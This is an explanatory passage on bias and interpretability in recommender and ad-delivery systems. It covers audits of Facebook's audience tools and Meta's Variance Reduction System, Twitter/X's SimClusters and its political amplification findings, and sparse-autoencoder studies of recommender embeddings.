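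Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues compared the two tools in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019). For the gender test, they gave both tools the same groups of 10,000 New York voters, with different proportions of men, and targeted the resulting audiences with the same advert for Google's search engine.

To work out an audience's racial and political makeup, the researchers used Facebook's estimates of how many people an advertiser could reach. They asked for the size of an audience in North Carolina, then asked again after excluding a large list of white voters. If the estimate fell by 37,000, about 37,000 of those voters had been in the audience. They did the same with lists of Black voters, Democrats and Republicans.

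| Source group | What the researchers measured | Lookalike Audience | Special Ad Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Women among the people reached | 96.1% | 91.2% |
| Men | Men among the people reached | Over 99% | Over 95% |
| Black voters | Share of the Black list / white list included | 61.0% / 16.0% | 62.3% / 12.3% |
| White voters | Share of the Black list / white list included | 16.9% / 42.0% | 10.4% / 35.8% |
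| Democrats | Share of the Democratic list / Republican list included | 51.6% / 31.8% | 42.2% / 25.8% |
| Republicans | Share of the Democratic list / Republican list included | 28.1% / 50.0% | 25.0% / 47.0% |

Removing gender reduced the gender skew only slightly. The racial gap between the two lists was at least as wide with the restricted tool, though slightly narrower when the researchers repeated the test with 20 different samples of each race. Unlike the gender figures, the race estimates cover only North Carolina voters, who made up a small part of each audience.

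The researchers also simulated an employer, Facebook, looking for people like its current staff. They generated all 12,356,604 possible addresses with two to five letters before "@fb.com", and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to users. They gave this list to Special Ad Audiences and advertised a job search site to the resulting audience. It was 88 per cent men, compared with 54 per cent for an audience built from random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48 per cent of it, compared with 15 per cent of the random-number audience. An employer who used the tool to avoid discrimination would have reproduced the make-up of its own workforce.

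Sapiezynski and colleagues' explanation was that the remaining data contained enough proxies to replace the missing fields. They did not accuse Facebook of building the tool incorrectly or breaking the settlement.

### How habits rebuild a removed attribute

Suppose a platform deletes gender from its data but keeps 25 habits, such as following a certain shop or using the app at a certain hour. For each habit, 60 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men have it. Half the users are women, and within each gender the habits are unrelated.

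Guessing that everyone who has one particular habit is a woman, and everyone else a man, would be right 60 per cent of the time. Going by the majority of five habits would be right about 68 per cent of the time, and using all 25 would raise that to about 85 per cent. With 101 habits, it would be about 98 per cent. No single habit reliably reveals gender, so an engineer who checked the inputs one at a time might consider them all harmless.

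The combined evidence follows from Bayes' rule. If $x_j$ records whether a user has habit $j$, then

$$\frac{P(\text{woman}\mid x)}{P(\text{man}\mid x)}=\frac{P(\text{woman})}{P(\text{man})}\prod_j\frac{P(x_j\mid\text{woman})}{P(x_j\mid\text{man})}.$$

Each habit a user has multiplies the odds of being a woman by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each one the user lacks divides them by 1.5. Someone with 15 of the 25 habits has odds of $1.5^{15-10}$, about 7.6 to 1, which is an 88 per cent chance.

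An audience tool can select likely women without calculating this chance. If an advertiser uploads a list of customers who all happen to be women, the program finds that each of the 25 habits is more common on the list than in the general population, at 60 per cent instead of 50. It gives each habit some weight, scores everyone else, and keeps the people with the highest scores. In this example, the score ranks users in exactly the same order as their chance of being a woman would.

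Keeping only the highest scores makes the skew much stronger. About 1.5 per cent of the users have at least 20 of the 25 habits, and 99.8 per cent of them are women. Sapiezynski and colleagues used the smallest audience that Facebook offered, 1 per cent of the US population. Real habits overlap (people who follow one fashion shop often follow another), so each adds less information than in the example, but a large platform can observe far more than 25 habits.

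Deleting the most revealing habit would hardly help, because the other 24 would predict gender nearly as well. Deleting every habit that correlates with gender might leave the tool with little data. A model based on embeddings can also combine many weak signals into one direction, and researchers have since found such a direction for gender in a fashion recommender. Even a complete list of the inputs may be hard to get at a company of this size. Facebook engineers have testified in court that no single employee could say where the company keeps all of a user's data.

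### The Variance Reduction System

The US Justice Department sued Meta on June 21, 2022, alleging that its algorithms for delivering housing adverts relied partly on characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects, such as sex and race. The court approved a settlement six days later. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Meta paid $115,054, the largest penalty the law then allowed, and stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing. It also had to build a new system to reduce the skew in delivery.

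In January 2023 Meta announced the result, the Variance Reduction System. TipRanks' *Meta Platforms issues update on ads fairness efforts* quotes Roy Austin Jr, Meta's vice-president of civil rights, as saying the system would "help advance the equitable distribution of ads". Meta later extended it to job and credit adverts, although the settlement covered only housing.

The system doesn't try to remove proxies from the model. It measures who sees an advert and changes the bids when the result is too uneven. "Variance" here has a simpler meaning than in statistics. For each group $g$, Meta compares two shares. The eligible ratio $E_g$ is the group's share of all the adverts that people in the chosen audience saw on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The delivery ratio $D_g$ is its share of the impressions of this advert, where one impression is one showing to one person. The variance is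 half the sum of the differences:

$$V=\tfrac12\sum_g\lvert E_g-D_g\rvert$$

If men account for 45 per cent of the eligible impressions but 60 per cent of an advert's actual impressions, the variance for gender is ½(0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15. To remove it, the system would have to move 150 of every 1,000 impressions from men to women.

Meta takes gender from what users report, but it estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes, with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It therefore relies on proxies to measure a skew that proxies helped to cause. Suppose that equal numbers of Black and white Americans have a certain surname, and that Black Americans are three times as likely as white Americans to live in a certain ZIP code. Leaving other groups aside, the method would give a person with that surname and ZIP code a 75 per cent chance of being Black.

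While an advert runs, the system measures the variance repeatedly and multiplies the advertiser's bid by a number that raises or lowers it for particular viewers. In the sawmill example, a multiplier of 1.2 would raise the advert's value for the second user from 3 cents to 3.6, enough to beat the rival at 3.5. A trained model determines whether to adjust up or down. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Meta's paper on the method, describes training the model by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones earn a reward.

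Imana and colleagues explain that the model adjusting the bids receives the latest variance and an embedding that summarizes the viewer. It doesn't receive the viewer's gender or race, so it can correct a gender skew only if the embedding contains information related to gender. Special Ad Audiences could similarly reproduce a skew without a gender field.

The settlement required that, among housing adverts with at least 1,000 impressions, the variance from eligible ratios be 10 per cent or less for 91.7 per cent of adverts by sex and 81.0 per cent by estimated race. The Justice Department announced that a court would oversee compliance until June 27, 2026, and that the consulting firm Guidehouse would check Meta's figures.

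For adverts with at least 300 impressions, the target for race was 80.1 per cent. In one of its reports, Guidehouse calculated that Meta had reached 81.3 per cent, the same figure Meta had reported. This match is stronger evidence that Meta calculated the figure correctly than that its data were accurate, because Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied. Guidehouse did not run its own adverts or see what advertisers paid.

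### Testing the system from outside

Imana and colleagues ran the same advert twice, once labelled as housing and once without the label. Meta switches the system on for any advert that the advertiser labels as housing, and it didn't reject non-housing adverts with that label. The researchers used six adverts, including one for a hair product that they expected to reach mostly Black women and one for golf that they expected to reach mostly white men. They ran 36 pairs, at $20 per advert, on lists of North Carolina voters balanced by race and gender.

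Without the label, the variance for race was above 10 per cent in all 18 pairs that measured it. With the label, it was below 10 per cent in all 18 and below 5 per cent in 15. The variance for gender had less room to improve because it was already below 5 per cent in 15 of 18 pairs without the label.

These figures probably make the system look better than it is. Meta doesn't publish the eligible ratios, so the researchers estimated them from the average delivery of their own labelled adverts, and each of those adverts is bound to be close to that average. Comparing the same advert with and without a label avoids this problem. The hair product advert's audience was 60 to 65 per cent Black without a label and 43 to 44 per cent Black when it was labelled as a housing advert, close to the share for the other labelled adverts.

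The advert reached 55 to 60 per cent when it was labelled as a job or credit advert. Meta had said it used the same system for jobs and credit, but the effect there was much weaker. This result is imprecise because it comes from a single advert and three audiences, but it suggests that Meta applied looser limits where the settlement set none.

The correction also reduced the reach of labelled adverts by 9.8 per cent on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12 per cent. In four of six comparisons with the hair product advert, the numbers became more equal, but both groups saw less of the advert.

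The researchers then tried a simpler method, dividing the $20 equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men and running a separate campaign for each. This reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. Ordinary advertisers may not know the race of their audiences, but Meta could divide budgets for them using the estimates it already makes.

Imana and colleagues also criticize the settlement for counting impressions instead of people. Under its rules, an advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have no gender variance. The targets also give equal weight to every advert above the minimum size. In a sample of 32,867 political adverts, the largest 19 per cent had 78.9 per cent of the impressions. If housing adverts follow the same pattern, Meta could leave its biggest campaigns uncorrected and still meet the target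 for race. The researchers don't say that Meta has done this, but they recommend that the reviewer check.

### Counting who saw the adverts

Facebook could have found most of this itself before 2019. It already told advertisers how many men and women had seen each advert, so it could have compared every job advert on the platform, whereas Ali and colleagues could afford to test only 11 kinds of job. It could also have estimated race from surnames and addresses, as it does now. For these comparisons, an engineer needs to know who could have seen an advert and who did, but doesn't need to interpret an embedding or name a latent factor.

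Meta could also have narrowed down the causes by experiment. It could have run the tests with swapped and invisible pictures on a much larger scale, and it had the bids and prices that outsiders never see. Such tests might show that a picture or a low budget caused a skew. They would not show which combination of a user's habits led the model to predict a click, but Meta can correct an advert's audience without knowing that.

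Regulators have also relied on this kind of evidence. The campaign group Global Witness ran real job adverts with neutral pictures and wording on Facebook, and found that Facebook showed them selectively by gender. A lawyer for the Dutch women's rights organization Bureau Clara Wichmann said in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (October 2026) that a ruling by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had confirmed that Meta's delivery of job adverts discriminates by gender.

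Counting works only for groups that somebody has decided to count and has labels for. Some labels were missing when Corpus and Koenecke studied a US state agency's Google campaign in 2024. The agency wanted its adverts, which offered help to people starting businesses, to reach men and women equally, but Google delivered them disproportionately to users it had labelled male. Google labelled users "unknown" if it hadn't inferred their gender, and targeting men and women separately would have excluded them. The researchers gave the unknown users a share of the budget too, which reduced the skew and cost less than targeting by gender alone.

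They also cite a campaign for food benefits in California that consistently reached too few Spanish speakers. Meta's system might not detect such a shortfall, because it measures gender and estimated race but not language. An advert could reach the right proportion of Hispanic users and still miss most of those who speak mainly Spanish.

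## Twitter and X: communities found in the follow graph and a political skew without a known cause

Twitter's engineers built SimClusters to find strangers' posts to show to users. The system sorts accounts into communities according to who follows them. Unlike Facebook's advertisers, who could look up the headings they had chosen, Twitter's users had no list of these communities to consult. Satuluri and colleagues at Twitter described the system in a 2020 conference paper, and X's help page *Communities Recommendations* describes the steps.

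The system treats accounts that people follow as producers and the people who follow them as consumers, though one person can be both. It compares producers by the cosine similarity of their followers. Since a consumer either follows an account or doesn't, the formula is simple:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{\text{followers of both}}{\sqrt{\text{followers of }a\,\times\,\text{followers of }b}}$$

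A program discards the weak similarities and divides the remaining network into communities. As with K-means, engineers choose the number of communities. X applies this to the 20 million most-followed accounts and gets about 145,000 communities, an average of about 138 accounts each. (Users also start and moderate groups that X calls Communities. Those are a different thing, although X uses SimClusters to recommend them.)

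### A user in two communities

Suppose five people follow some of four accounts, two belonging to football reporters and two to astronomers.

| | Reporter 1 | Reporter 2 | Astronomer 1 | Astronomer 2 | Interest in communities 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (2, 0) |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (2, 0) |
| Cem | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | (0, 2) |
| Dee | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | (0, 2) |
| Eve | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (2, 1) |

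The two reporters have the same three followers, so their similarity is 1. The astronomers share two followers and have a similarity of 2/√6, or 0.82. Astronomer 1 shares only Eve with each reporter, for a similarity of 0.33. If the program discards similarities below 0.7, the reporters form community 1 and the astronomers community 2.

Each producer belongs to at most one community at this stage, but consumers can be interested in several. The last column counts how many accounts each person follows in each community. Eve is interested in both, with twice as much weight on the first. The real system also removes small values from these vectors.

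Posts get their vectors from the people who like them. Suppose astronomer 2 writes about a comet. The post starts at (0, 0), and when Cem likes it, the system adds Cem's vector and the post moves to (0, 2). Its dot product with Ana's vector is zero, so SimClusters gives no reason to show it to Ana. Then Eve likes it too, and the post moves to (2, 3). The dot product with Ana's vector is now 4. Ana may well see the post because a football fan liked it, without the program ever analyzing its text.

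### 145,000 numbers without names

X describes these vectors as "sparse, interpretable", and they are easier to interpret than the factors from the Netflix Prize. Rotating the communities would split accounts between them, which the method forbids when it forms them. An engineer can print the accounts in community 1, see two football reporters and be fairly confident about what the community has in common.

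At one minute each, doing this for all 145,000 communities would keep one person busy for more than a year, and Twitter wrote in 2023 that it updated them every three weeks. The program stores each community as a number. Separate programs link the numbers to named topics, for example by adding up the interest vectors of everyone who follows a topic. A topic can match several communities this way, and a community can match several topics.

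Some communities may have no topic. Social Media Today quotes Twitter as saying that communities range from a few thousand users, for individual groups of friends, to hundreds of millions. An engineer who doesn't know a group of friends might learn nothing from a list of the accounts that link them. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) lists the meaning of each cluster among the things X has not published, though X's staff may have names for the biggest ones.

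Some of the communities are very likely political, even though nothing in the procedure refers to politics, because people who follow one conservative politician often follow others. Political communities alone wouldn't give either side an advantage. Twitter could check whether its ranking gave one side an advantage because it had excluded a large group of users from the ranking since the day it was introduced.

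### Two groups of users

Twitter originally showed people the posts of accounts they followed, newest first. In 2016 it introduced a timeline ranked by a machine-learning model, which included some posts from accounts they didn't follow. A random 1 per cent of users worldwide kept the chronological timeline. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), Huszár, Belli and colleagues compared this group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a sample of 4 per cent of the other users. Several of the researchers worked at Twitter.

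They found 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in seven countries and counted who saw the legislators' tweets between April 1 and August 15, 2020. A user had seen a tweet if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. For any set of tweets $T$, the amplification is

$$a(T)=\frac{\text{share of the ranked group that saw a tweet from }T}{\text{share of the chronological group that saw one}}-1.$$

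If 5 per cent of the ranked group and 2 per cent of the chronological group saw a party's tweets, the party's amplification is 150 per cent.

The ranked timeline increased the reach of every party, in some cases by more than 200 per cent. In six of the seven countries, the largest mainstream party of the right gained more than the largest of the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where the Conservatives gained 167 per cent and the Liberals 43 per cent, and in the United Kingdom, where the Conservatives gained 176 per cent and Labour 112 per cent. The other four were the United States, Japan, France and Spain. In Germany the difference was not statistically significant.

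The result for American news was weaker. The researchers looked at about 100 million tweets linking to articles and sorted the sources by political leaning, using ratings from AllSides and Ad Fontes Media. Strongly right-leaning sources gained slightly more than strongly left-leaning ones. By AllSides' ratings, partisan sources on both sides also gained more than centrist ones, but the results differed somewhat with Ad Fontes' ratings, which place more left-leaning outlets near the centre.

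Random assignment makes it very unlikely that the two groups started with different politics. But people with chronological timelines still saw what friends with ranked timelines had found and shared, which probably made the measured differences smaller than the true ones. Twitter had also used comparisons between the groups to improve its ranking, so the experiment had partly shaped the ranking that the researchers measured.

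### No skew among individual politicians

When Huszár and colleagues calculated amplification for each politician separately, the difference between parties was no longer statistically significant. Some politicians gained up to 400 per cent in reach, and others lost reach.

This is possible because a party's reach counts each person once, however many of its politicians that person sees. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and the same number of users are on the chronological timeline as on the ranked one. On the chronological timeline, every politician reaches 100 people, and nobody sees more than one of them. On the ranked timeline, every politician reaches 200, so all four have an amplification of 100 per cent. If the first party's politicians reach 400 different people, the party's amplification is also 100 per cent. If the second party's politicians both reach the same 200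 people, the party's amplification is zero, because it reached 200 people on the chronological timeline too.

The skew could therefore mean that ranking showed right-wing parties' posts to more people and left-wing parties' posts repeatedly to the same people. Alternatively, the test may have missed a difference among individuals because politicians within each party varied so much.

### Why the right gained more

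Twitter announced the findings in October 2021 and wrote that the study identified what was happening. Rumman Chowdhury, who led its machine-learning ethics team, called the reason it was happening "a significantly more difficult question", according to Engadget's *Twitter says its algorithms amplify the ‘political right’*. Chowdhury wanted her team to investigate two possible causes next, according to SiliconANGLE's *Twitter research reveals its algorithm prefers right-leaning content*. One was an unintended bias in the model, and the other was what people tweeted and how, along with world events. She added that it might be both.

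Greater attention to governing parties doesn't seem to explain the skew, because Canada's Conservatives were in opposition and leaving out senior members of government made little difference. An appetite for extreme views doesn't fit the data either, because far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate parties in the same country.

Huszár and colleagues thought the parties might be using Twitter differently. Researchers at New York University offered a more specific explanation in The Washington Post's *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?* (2021). Their data suggested that conservative politicians were more often "ratioed", meaning that a post gets far more replies than likes, usually because people are attacking it. A model that predicts engagement may promote such a post because angry replies also count as engagement.

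Twitter's later code makes this more plausible. According to Bekavac and Mayer, the notes to the 2023 release gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. Suppose the model predicts that a reader has a 5 per cent chance of liking one post and a 0.5 per cent chance of replying to it. For a second post, it predicts a 2 per cent chance of each. If a like counts as 1, the first post scores 0.05 + 27 × 0.005 = 0.185. The second scores 0.02 + 27 × 0.02 = 0.56, about three times as much, although the reader is less likely to like it. These weights date from 2023, and the 2020 weights may have been different.

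An explanation based on mockery would also have to account for the lack of a skew among individuals. If conservatives gained because people attacked them, the individual conservatives under attack should show large gains. Mockery could still be the cause if the attacks mainly changed who saw the posts. Replies from opponents might lead the model to show a post to more opponents, who follow none of the party's politicians, and that would increase the party's total audience. Nobody has published a test of this.

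Twitter's engineers could have tested possible causes of the skew, because they had the model and records of what people saw. They could have reranked a sample of old timelines with the weight of replies set to zero. If most of the party gap had vanished, replies would have been a main cause. They could also have reranked the timelines without posts from accounts the user didn't follow. A live trial on a small random group could have shown how people behaved on the changed timelines, which reranking old ones can't do.

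Such tests might not have settled whether the cause was the model or the users, as Chowdhury put it. If users reply angrily to conservatives, and the company has decided to give replies a lot of weight, the skew depends on both.

### After 2020

Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and later renamed it X, so evidence from after the purchase concerns a different recommender. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) again compared people's ranked timelines with chronological ones. News outlets were much more prominent in the chronological timelines. The ranking amplified Musk's account far more than any other. Musk had denied receiving special treatment.

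This study measured an account's amplification as the number of its tweets in the ranked timelines minus the number in the chronological ones. An account that goes from 100 tweets to 300 gains 200, while one that goes from 1 to 10 gains only 9, even though the first increase is threefold and the second is tenfold. The measure therefore favours famous accounts, and Musk's lead could be due to either a special boost or ordinary popularity.

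Bekavac and Mayer also cite an audit from the 2024 American presidential election, in which researchers set up new accounts and found that the accounts' default timelines leaned right. New accounts have no history of likes and replies, so their owners' behaviour can't have caused the lean. It could have come from what other users engaged with or from a decision at X.

### The code of 2023

On March 31, 2023, Twitter published much of its recommendation code. Musk wrote that outsiders would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". The release included the programs that build SimClusters, but not the trained models or the data. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explained that the missing models and data were crucial, because the code doesn't specify how to rank tweets. Models learn that from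 how people engaged with earlier tweets.

Readers found labels in the code for posts by Musk, by Democrats and by Republicans. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher in Hamburg, later treated such labels as direct evidence of a preference for Musk. Solomon Messing, writing for CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, linked them to the company's internal statistics. Messing's more cautious reading is probably better, because such labels would let Twitter count how often people saw each party's posts without changing the ranking.

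X updated the code in September 2025, and Bekavac and Mayer audited that version, which has about 615,000 lines. They started with the finished timeline and traced each decision back until they reached either its source or a "dead-end", where the running code depended on something X hadn't published. They found 13 dead-ends. One was the ranking model, and another was the set of 30 weights for combining its predictions. The public code sets all 30 weights to zero, so running the formula with them would give every post a score of zero.

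A learned model has replaced the written rule for how the blue checkmark affects ranking. In 2023 the code multiplied the scores of paying, verified authors by 4 for people who followed them and by 2 for people who didn't. By 2025 those rules no longer ran. The ranking model instead received the author's verification status as one of its inputs, and its training determined how it used that input. Someone reading the 2025 code therefore can't tell whether verified authors still have an advantage.

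The 2025 version also used Grok, X's language model, to label posts as "slop", "low quality" or politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the political label was only for statistics, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that used it for ranking. They couldn't check how Grok assigned the labels because X didn't publish the definitions or the prompts. By contrast, SimClusters uses a published procedure, but the communities it finds have no names.

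The audit also showed that a partial release is easy to misread. The files still contained old pipelines from 2023, with 36 references to settings that no longer existed. These references looked like further dead ends until Bekavac and Mayer checked whether anything still called that code.

### A learned model in place of written features

The code that X released in January 2026 was a rewrite built around a transformer based on Grok. X says it has removed the hand-engineered features (inputs designed by people, such as an author's reputation score) and "most heuristics", or rules of thumb. The model works mainly from the sequence of posts that a user liked, replied to or shared.

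The notes to the May 2026 version mostly support this, as long as "most" isn't read as "all". People still wrote the filters that remove old posts, duplicates and posts with muted words, as well as the rules that lower the scores of repeated posts by the same author and adjust the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. They also chose which actions the model predicts. These rules are easy to read, but they don't determine which posts the model treats as similar.

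Wiedemann objected in January that any preference for angry or right-wing content was now in the trained model, where a reader of the code couldn't find it. He argued that nobody at X would have to write such a preference down if the model had learned that anger gets reactions. This could reasonably explain a skew, and the mockery hypothesis has the same logic, but Wiedemann was commenting on the release and had not measured the model.

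X's May release included a small trained model that anyone can run. On August 13, 2026, X released a codebase 10 to 15 times larger, which included the weights for different signals, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reports that X withheld the Grok systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, so that spammers couldn't study them. X also began testing a page where some users can check whether X has applied labels that limit their reach.

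With the weights public, an outsider can now repeat the arithmetic of likes and replies with X's own numbers. But even the complete code doesn't contain the categories, which can change while every line of the program stays the same. In the example with the reporters and astronomers, suppose Ana and Ben both start to follow astronomer 1. That astronomer now has five followers and a similarity of 3/√15, or 0.77, with each reporter, but only 2/√10, or 0.63, with astronomer 2. With the same cutoff of 0.7, astronomer 1 moves into community 1, the football community. Cem, who has never followed a football reporter, now has an interest in that community.

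An engineer who wondered about Cem could print the members of community 1 and find the astronomer. X's newer model has no such list. It looks up embeddings with several hash functions, which are formulas that turn an account's or post's identifier into row numbers in a table. Unrelated accounts can share a row, so a row may not describe any one account.

Before the August release, X let outside researchers examine the code, and they trained and ran its scoring system themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). This is good evidence that the code works, but much weaker evidence about what X's own model has learned, because its groupings, like Spotify's genres, depend on which users' data it was trained on.

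## Looking inside recommenders with sparse autoencoders

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups used sparse autoencoders, which other researchers had developed for language models, to try to extract groupings as readable as SimClusters communities from recommenders' embeddings. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an embedding as a few active features out of many. Researchers hope that each feature has one meaning.

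Researchers collect the embeddings from a trained recommender and train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild each one from a small number of features. They look at which users or items activate a feature most strongly, and often ask a language model to name what these have in common. Finally, they turn the feature up or down and check whether the recommendations change as they would expect from the name. The recommender's weights stay the same throughout.

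### More tastes than numbers

A recommender may use only 64 numbers to describe each viewer but need to distinguish far more than 64 tastes. It can do this if each taste has its own direction in the embedding space and the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Single coordinates are then hard to interpret because each one contributes to many tastes.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers and there are three tastes, with westerns at (1, 0), horror at (−0.5, 0.87) and musicals at (−0.5, −0.87). A viewer who likes horror with a strength of 2 has the embedding (−1, 1.73). An equally keen fan of musicals has the embedding (−1, −1.73), so the first number is the same for both viewers.

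An autoencoder with three features can separate them. Its first half, the encoder, takes the dot product of the horror fan's embedding with each of the three directions, which gives −1 for westerns, 2 for horror and −1 for musicals. The encoder replaces negative results with zero, so only the horror feature stays active. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each direction by its feature's activation and adds up the results, which restores (−1, 1.73).

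For an embedding $e$, the usual formulas are

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,e+b),\qquad \hat e=W_{\text{dec}}\,z.$$

ReLU is the step that replaces negative numbers with zero, $z$ is the list of activations, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Nobody supplies the directions. The program learns them by minimizing

$$L=\lVert e-\hat e\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j .$$

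The first term is the error in rebuilding the embedding, and the second is a penalty on the total activation. In the example, activations of 1, 3 and 1 rebuild the horror fan's embedding equally well, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. But they add up to 5 instead of 2, so the single active feature gives a lower loss. This penalty also changes when the axes turn, unlike the sum of squares in matrix factorization, so minimizing the loss favors some directions over others. Some versions control the number of active features more directly by keeping only the $k$ largest activations.

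In this example, the method can't distinguish a viewer who likes all three genres equally from one who likes none of them, because both have the embedding (0, 0). Superposition works only if each person has a few of the many possible tastes.

Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, a paper from Amazon, give a reason to expect superposition in user embeddings. Suppose a shopper's embedding is the average of the embeddings of everything the shopper bought, and that 70 per cent of the purchases are typical of dog owners and 30 per cent of new parents. The embedding will then be roughly 0.7 times the average dog owner's purchase plus 0.3 times the average new parent's. With weights $w_k$ and one direction $d_k$ for each pattern of behaviour,

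$$u\approx\sum_k w_k\,d_k .$$

This follows from the arithmetic for averaged embeddings, if people behave as mixtures of a few patterns. It is only a plausible approximation for transformers, which Kozaczuk and colleagues later tested.

### Naming a feature

Training produces features identified only by number, and a language model can name thousands of them cheaply. For each feature, Kozaczuk and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 information about ten users who activated it strongly and ten who did not activate it, and asked for a name, a description and a confidence score. They ignored features scoring below 0.6 in later searches. Claude did not receive the embeddings, so each name is a guess based on 20 users' histories.

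Some of the language model's guesses at feature names were wrong. In a film recommender, some features tracked how much people watched rather than what they watched. The researchers found these by comparing the users who activated each feature most strongly with other people who had seen a similar number of films. If no genre or period was more common in either group, they replaced the language model's name with "heavy-watcher engagement axis". Without this check, a search for fans of Hollywood films could have returned people who watched a lot of everything.

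The confidence scores also depend on which language model gives them. Kozaczuk and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B rename the features of a shopping model. Llama's names were close to Claude's, but it gave almost every feature a confidence of about 0.92, so the threshold no longer excluded anything.

Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), in *From Knots to Knobs*, named features using tags that MovieLens users had typed for films, rather than a language model. For each tag, they looked for the feature it matched most distinctively. One feature was the best match for "hannibal lecter", "anthony hopkins", "ralph fiennes", "edward norton" and "fbi". These tags fit together because the actors and the FBI all appear in films about Lecter, a fictional serial killer.

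Another feature matched "space action", "space adventure" and "classic sci-fi". The first *Star Wars* film has all three tags and accounts for more than 0.6 per cent of all user-assigned tags. It is therefore unclear from the tags whether this feature represents a kind of film or mainly one very popular film.

### Genres, decades and popularity

In *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025) examined two recommenders trained on the same MovieLens ratings. One used matrix factorization, and the other used neural collaborative filtering, which replaces the dot product with a small neural network.

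They added a term to the autoencoder's loss, because a rebuilt embedding can be close to the original and still rank films differently. For a random sample $S$ of user–film pairs, the term compares the recommender's original score $\hat y_{ui}$ with the score $\tilde y_{ui}$ that it gives after rebuilding:

$$L_{\text{pred}}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(u,i)\in S}\left(\hat y_{ui}-\tilde y_{ui}\right)^2$$

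The rebuilt embeddings reproduced the original top-30 lists poorly without this term, but the features became less coherent when it was weighted too heavily, so the researchers needed an intermediate weight.

The training used no genre labels. Afterwards, GPT-4.5 examined each feature's top items and named any consistent theme. Arviv and colleagues then measured purity, the share of a feature's top films that fit its name according to MovieLens's labels.

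| Feature | Factorization, top 10 | Factorization, top 50 | Neural model, top 10 | Neural model, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 100% | 100% | 90% | 66% |
| Horror | 100% | 100% | 90% | 96% |
| Drama | 100% | 98% | 80% | 65% |
| Animation | 40% | 48% | 100% | 76% |
| Crime | 80% | 52% | 50% | 48% |
| Action | 90% | 60% | None found | None found |
| 1990s action | 100% | 94% | 100% | 98% |
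| 1980s comedy | None found | None found | 100% | 86% |

Each recommender also had a feature for popularity. The ten films that activated it most ranked, on average, in the top 4.35 per cent by popularity for the factorization model and the top 1.04 per cent for the neural model.

Purity is hard to judge without knowing how common a genre is. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) found that dramas made up 47 per cent of the ratings in a larger MovieLens collection and animated films 8 per cent. If the proportions are similar here, a feature whose top 50 films are 48 per cent animated is more selective for its genre than one whose top 50 are 65 per cent drama. "Animation" is still a poor name for the first feature, because just over half of its top films are not animated.

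The figures are also probably somewhat too high, because Arviv and colleagues tuned the autoencoder to make each feature's top 30 items resemble one another, and GPT-4.5 chose names to fit the top items. Some errors made the figures too low instead. The researchers report that crime films without the "crime" label lowered the purity of the neural model's crime feature.

The neural model had no general action feature, but it had a very pure one for action films of the 1990s, so the missing genre doesn't mean that it ignored action films. With only 22 features for the whole film catalogue, a feature for one decade may have taken the place of a broader one. In music data from the online service Last.fm, trance and reggae likewise had features only in the factorization, and emo only in the neural model. Engineers who examined different recommenders would therefore get different lists of categories,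 even though the recommenders had learned from the same people.

Klenitskiy and colleagues looked for finer categories with a much wider autoencoder. Their recommender was a small transformer that learned to predict the next film in a viewer's history and represented each step of the history with 64 numbers. The autoencoder rewrote these as 2,048 features. Besides genres, its features included films not in English, films from the 1980s, films from around 2004 and 2005, and Japanese anime. MovieLens has no genre labels for these categories, so they were unspecified, but a film critic could easily have anticipated them.

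Even the anime feature only partly matches its name. In the 100 examples that activated it most, 63 per cent of the activation was on animated films and 58 per cent was on films originally in Japanese.

For each genre, the researchers also compared the best of the 2,048 features with the best of the transformer's original 64 numbers. The average correlation with the genre was 0.44 for the best features and 0.20 for the best original numbers. Some of this gain may come from having 32 times as many candidates. The features were sparse only relative to their total number, since an average of 102 were active at a time, more than the 64 numbers they replaced.

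### One category or several

The same autoencoder had a feature for the *Star Wars* series, with 69 per cent of its strongest activation on films with "Star Wars" in the title. It also had separate features for *Episode I* and *Episode IV*, with 97 and 98 per cent of their activation on those films respectively. Researchers use the term feature splitting when one concept is spread over several narrower features.

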